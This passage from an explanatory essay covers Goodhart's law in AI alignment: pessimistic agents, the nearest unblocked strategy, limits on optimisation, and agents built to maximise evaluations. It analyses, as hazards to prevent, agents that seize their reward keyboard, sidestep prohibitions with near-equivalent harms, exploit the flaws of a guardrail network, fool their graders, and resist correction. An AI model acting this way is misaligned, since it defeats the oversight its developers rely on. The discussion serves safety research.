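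One reply, suggested by Cohen and Hutter, is to include every world-model that a computer could in principle approximate, which they consider a large enough set to make the assumption harmless. This makes the calculations impossible in practice and spreads the prior weight thinly. If every extra bit in a model's description halves its prior weight, a model that takes 100 bits starts at about 10⁻³⁰. If the false model in the safety theorem has that weight, keeping the risk to 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be no more than about 10⁻³². With β this close to 1, the agent must consider a vast number of far-fetched models, so the broad prior that makes the guarantee credible also makes the agent more likely to freeze. Cohen and Hutter answer that the mentor could make all the decisions for a long initial period, during which the true model would gain weight.

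Deferring to a mentor also helps with excessive caution. If a human operator adjusts the reactor and nothing explodes, the agent can reject the theory that predicted an explosion. The mentor only has to act safely, which is easier than recognising every dangerous plan that a machine might propose. But deferral does not protect against a plan that all the agent's theories wrongly rate as safe, because the agent then has no reason to defer.

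The guarantee can also hold when the true theory is not on the list, provided that for every action, some theory the agent takes seriously predicts at least as much harm as the action would really cause. In Cohen and Hutter's proof, a false model provides this protection. Designers could give the delivery robot a similar theory, in which its margin follows the straight line up to 1 metre per second and the brakes fail at any higher speed. Slow tests cannot distinguish this theory from one in which the line continues, so it keeps its share of the weight and limits the robot to half its safe speed.

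This theory would not help on a wet floor at 0.9 metres per second, so designers would need a separate theory for that danger and for each other danger they could think of. Bengio and colleagues suggest working with partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong, but they leave this as an open problem.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Designers more often forbid particular bad actions than demand proof of safety. Yudkowsky argues that such prohibitions fail predictably. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an agent that rates option X highest. When the designers penalise X, the agent switches to X′, the most similar option that the penalty does not cover. For example, a machine told to make people happy might give them heroin. If its designers forbid heroin, it will probably find another drug or trick with much the same effect. Each new prohibition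 may seem to work until the machine becomes able to consider more options.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions under which to expect this:

- The agent searches for whatever satisfies its criterion, so the reason it favoured X also applies to similar options.
- The domain is too rich for designers to be sure they have described every relevant neighbour of X. They can list every square in noughts and crosses, but not every harmful molecule.
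- The agent has no complete criterion for what people value. A chess program does have one for winning, so its designers need not keep patching its definition of a win.

A valid pessimistic bound forbids an option until every plausible theory rates it as safe, so designers do not have to describe the bad options one by one. The search continues, the objective may still be flawed, and the domain is as rich as before, but that richness no longer guarantees that the constraint will miss some harmful options. *Nearest unblocked strategy* itself recommends confining AI systems to approved categories of action instead of trying to list the forbidden ones.

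Suppose the designers have labelled heroin as harmful. One theory of what they meant is that only heroin is harmful, another is that all opioids are, and a third is that every mood-altering drug is. A cautious agent will refuse a new opioid as long as it gives enough weight to one of the broader theories. But if none of its theories covers electrodes in the brain, it may use those instead. In that case the bound was never valid, and the nearest unblocked strategy is whichever harmful option all the theories left out.

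Pessimism over theories can also cover some doubt about the goal, which a bound on a single learned quantity cannot do. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose operators type its reward on a keyboard. The agent considers one theory in which the reward is whatever number somebody types, and another in which it is how satisfied the operators are. Seizing the keyboard scores very well under the first theory but terribly under the second, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent does not seize it. Cohen and Hutter's argument for this is informal.

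Bengio and colleagues analyse a similar case with two theories, one about actual harm and the other about recorded harm. The two make the same predictions while the record is accurate, so a cautious guardrail can keep both and refuse an action that would falsify the record. If the record is wrong even once, the data will favour the theory about recorded harm.

They also warn that a practical guardrail would need a neural network to estimate the risk, and that the system proposing actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. This is the fourth premise of Goodhart's Curse, that the search also selects for flaws in the correction.

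### The case for a limit on optimisation

If nobody can guarantee a valid bound for a capable agent, developers could limit how strongly they optimise it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs such a limit. They begin with the ways in which a trained model falls short of the best possible one:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

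Approximation error arises because the network cannot represent every function, estimation error because the training data are finite, and optimisation error because training stops before it finds the best settings. Optimisation error can be negative, because stopping early sometimes gives a model that does better on new data, but the total of the three errors cannot. The written objective also leaves out part of what the developers want.

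Whether strong optimisation then does harm depends largely on the tail of the gap between the objective and the real goal. Nobody can measure this tail without writing down the real goal, which nobody can do, so developers cannot know in advance where further optimisation starts to make things worse. Maier and colleagues add that a capable agent with the wrong goal would tend to keep itself running, acquire resources and resist correction, since these help with almost any goal. Developers who discovered that point by passing it might therefore be unable to go back. It would be safer to stop well before it, by ending training early or restricting the model's capacity.

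For a strict safety requirement, the danger does not even depend on heavy tails, since the errors in the running example were normal.

The argument is weaker as a forecast. An unknown tail is not necessarily heavy, yet Maier and colleagues call the regime in which optimisation becomes harmful a plausible default. They say avoiding it requires the gap to have a thinner tail than the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a counterexample with a bounded goal and an exponential error. The error has the heavier tail, but the goal stops improving and does not get worse.

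Researchers have also predicted the effects of stronger optimisation in narrow settings, as Gao and colleagues did with their best-of-n curve. Gao and colleagues could do this because a large reward model stood in for the true goal, but no such stand-in exists for everything people value. Limiting optimisation runs into the same problem, because developers who cannot locate the breaking point cannot tell whether a given limit comes before it. Maier and colleagues do not propose a specific limit.

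A contributor to the online discussion *some of my disagreements with list of lethalities* compares Goodhart's law to overfitting, which developers already reduce with regularisation. On this view, an agent with well-calibrated uncertainty about its reward could calculate a bound on how far it might stray from the true reward. This bound would replace a general limit on optimisation, but only if the uncertainty were calibrated for the unusual options that a strong search finds. The last step of Maier and colleagues' argument is also open to dispute, as they acknowledge, because some researchers doubt that capable agents would inevitably seek resources and resist correction.

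### The case against maximising evaluations

Some AI alignment researchers think the problem is what the agent is trying to do, not how strongly developers optimise it. If an agent's only aim is to find the plan that a grader rates most highly, it benefits from any plan that fools the grader. Its designers then need a grader that won't give a top score to any bad plan a very capable agent could devise. These researchers expect every attempt to build such a grader to fail, and conclude that nobody should design an agent that needs one.

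They compare two children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. The first can get what he wants by deceiving her. The second may misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for plans that mislead him, because following them would mean working less hard. He may still compare a few plans and choose the one that seems best, but a high rating is not his goal. His values don't have to be perfect either. A pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will both probably do well at school.

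By this standard, Cohen and Hutter's agent has the wrong design, because it searches for the policy with the highest pessimistic value. If that value is too high for some policy, the search will tend to find that policy. Cohen and Hutter must reply that a valid bound contains no such errors, but whether the bound is valid again depends on the list of theories.

Critics reply that somebody still has to give the agent the right values. Training might leave a child valuing difficult work instead of learning, so that he takes harder and harder courses until his grades collapse. An agent rewarded for making diamonds might come to value pictures of diamonds if its trainers sometimes mistook the pictures for diamonds. It would not be fooling itself, but it would still optimise strongly for the wrong thing. The mismatch with the designers' goal would then lie in the agent's values instead of in the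 grader. Designers would still need to detect it, and could use many of the same oversight methods.

Another reply is that people still fall for scams and destructive ideologies, even though they mostly do not try to fool themselves. An agent that matched the output of a whole society would have to consider a great many ideas, and could come across dangerous ones without looking for them. It might also lose out to rivals that search more aggressively.

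Defenders answer that an agent can choose what to think about, and would avoid lines of thought it expects to be misleading. They add that people usually compare only two or three plans. Comparing so few reduces selection error, but a capable agent's three plans would not be a random sample, because the process that produced them would already have searched a much larger set and may have favoured plans that only look good.
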